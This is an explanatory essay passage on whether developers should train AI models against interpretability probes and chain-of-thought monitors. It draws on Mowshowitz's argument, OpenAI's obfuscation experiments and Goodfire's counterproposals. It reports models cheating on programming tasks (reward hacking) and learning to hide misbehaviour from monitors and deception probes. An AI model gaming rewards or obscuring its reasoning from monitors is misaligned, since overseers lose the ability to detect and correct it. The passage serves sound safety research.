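The best-known objection predates this work. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on the method that produced it or on the technique they use to inspect that method. Developers need the inspection technique to detect misbehaviour. If training penalises whatever the technique detects, the model may behave better or may become harder to inspect, and the developers can no longer tell which.

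Trained models can learn to defeat detectors. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, reported this for a monitor of written reasoning, and *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) reported it for deception probes. Mowshowitz's argument rests on the OpenAI experiment, in which a language model read the policy's chain of thought (the reasoning the policy writes before an answer) and penalised signs of cheating on programming tasks.

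That experiment weakens one of Goodfire's main defences. Goodfire emphasises that no gradient can flow through its probes, but OpenAI's policy also learnt from a reward, without a gradient through the monitor. The penalty helped at first and backfired only later in training, so a good result after 360 steps doesn't rule out a later failure. The incentives did differ, however. OpenAI's policy could get more reward by cheating on the tasks, which gave it a reason to evade the monitor. Goodfire rewarded corrections and retractions, and no competing term rewarded false claims.

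Mowshowitz extends the rule to indirect pressure. On his view, even if no gradients reach the chain of thought, a developer who repairs only the training problems that a monitor reveals still favours models whose problems the monitor can't find. Baker and colleagues thought this effect might be very slight and had no empirical evidence of it. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid removing preference pairs based on their activations, as Xiao and Aranguri did. But such a filter acts once, on fixed data, so it gives the policy far less opportunity to adapt than a reward that scores every new response.

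In Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), chief scientist Tom McGrath agrees that naively sending gradients through a probe teaches the model to fool the probe. But he says that simple changes, such as running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, have kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. He warns that ruling out the approach too early could prevent researchers from finding versions that work.

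McGrath also proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training tools run at every step, so they need to use little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. A test before deployment happens once, so developers can use slower methods, including AI agents that investigate a model's internals. This resembles Cundy and Gleave's advice to keep some monitors out of training. Separating the tools works only if they fail in different ways, and McGrath concedes that shared assumptions about how networks represent concepts limit how different they can be. He describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before use on a frontier model.

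McGrath's wider plan includes editing the training update itself. In his example, a model trains on mathematical text written in the style of a pirate. A sparse autoencoder splits the resulting update into parts, some related to mathematics and others to pirate speech, and the developer keeps only the mathematical ones. McGrath reports that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model learns the style another way. He says other algorithms can make the selection, but he doesn't describe them in the essay. The results on hallucinations provide little evidence about whether this would work, since Prasad and colleagues never edited a gradient.

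Training on a probe is riskier when little else could reveal a failure. A web search can catch hallucinations even if the probe stops working, but a model's text may not reveal that it is lying, so a probe may be one of the few sources of evidence of deception. Developers already rely on such evidence. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, activation probes are the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system, followed by models that review the monitored models' reasoning and tool use. The case for keeping probes out of the reward is therefore much stronger for deception than for factual accuracy.

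OpenAI's position on written reasoning is close to Mowshowitz's. Its guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September 2026, recommend that automated graders not see a model's chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is not easy to ensure, as graders saw the reasoning by accident in some training of recent OpenAI models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

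Mowshowitz's rule of training only on outputs keeps graders away from the reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee that monitoring will keep working. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that such training can still make the reasoning less useful to a monitor, and proposes two ways to reduce the effect. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it also evaluates how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before deployment. Such tests could reveal a loss of monitorability even when no grader has seen the reasoning.
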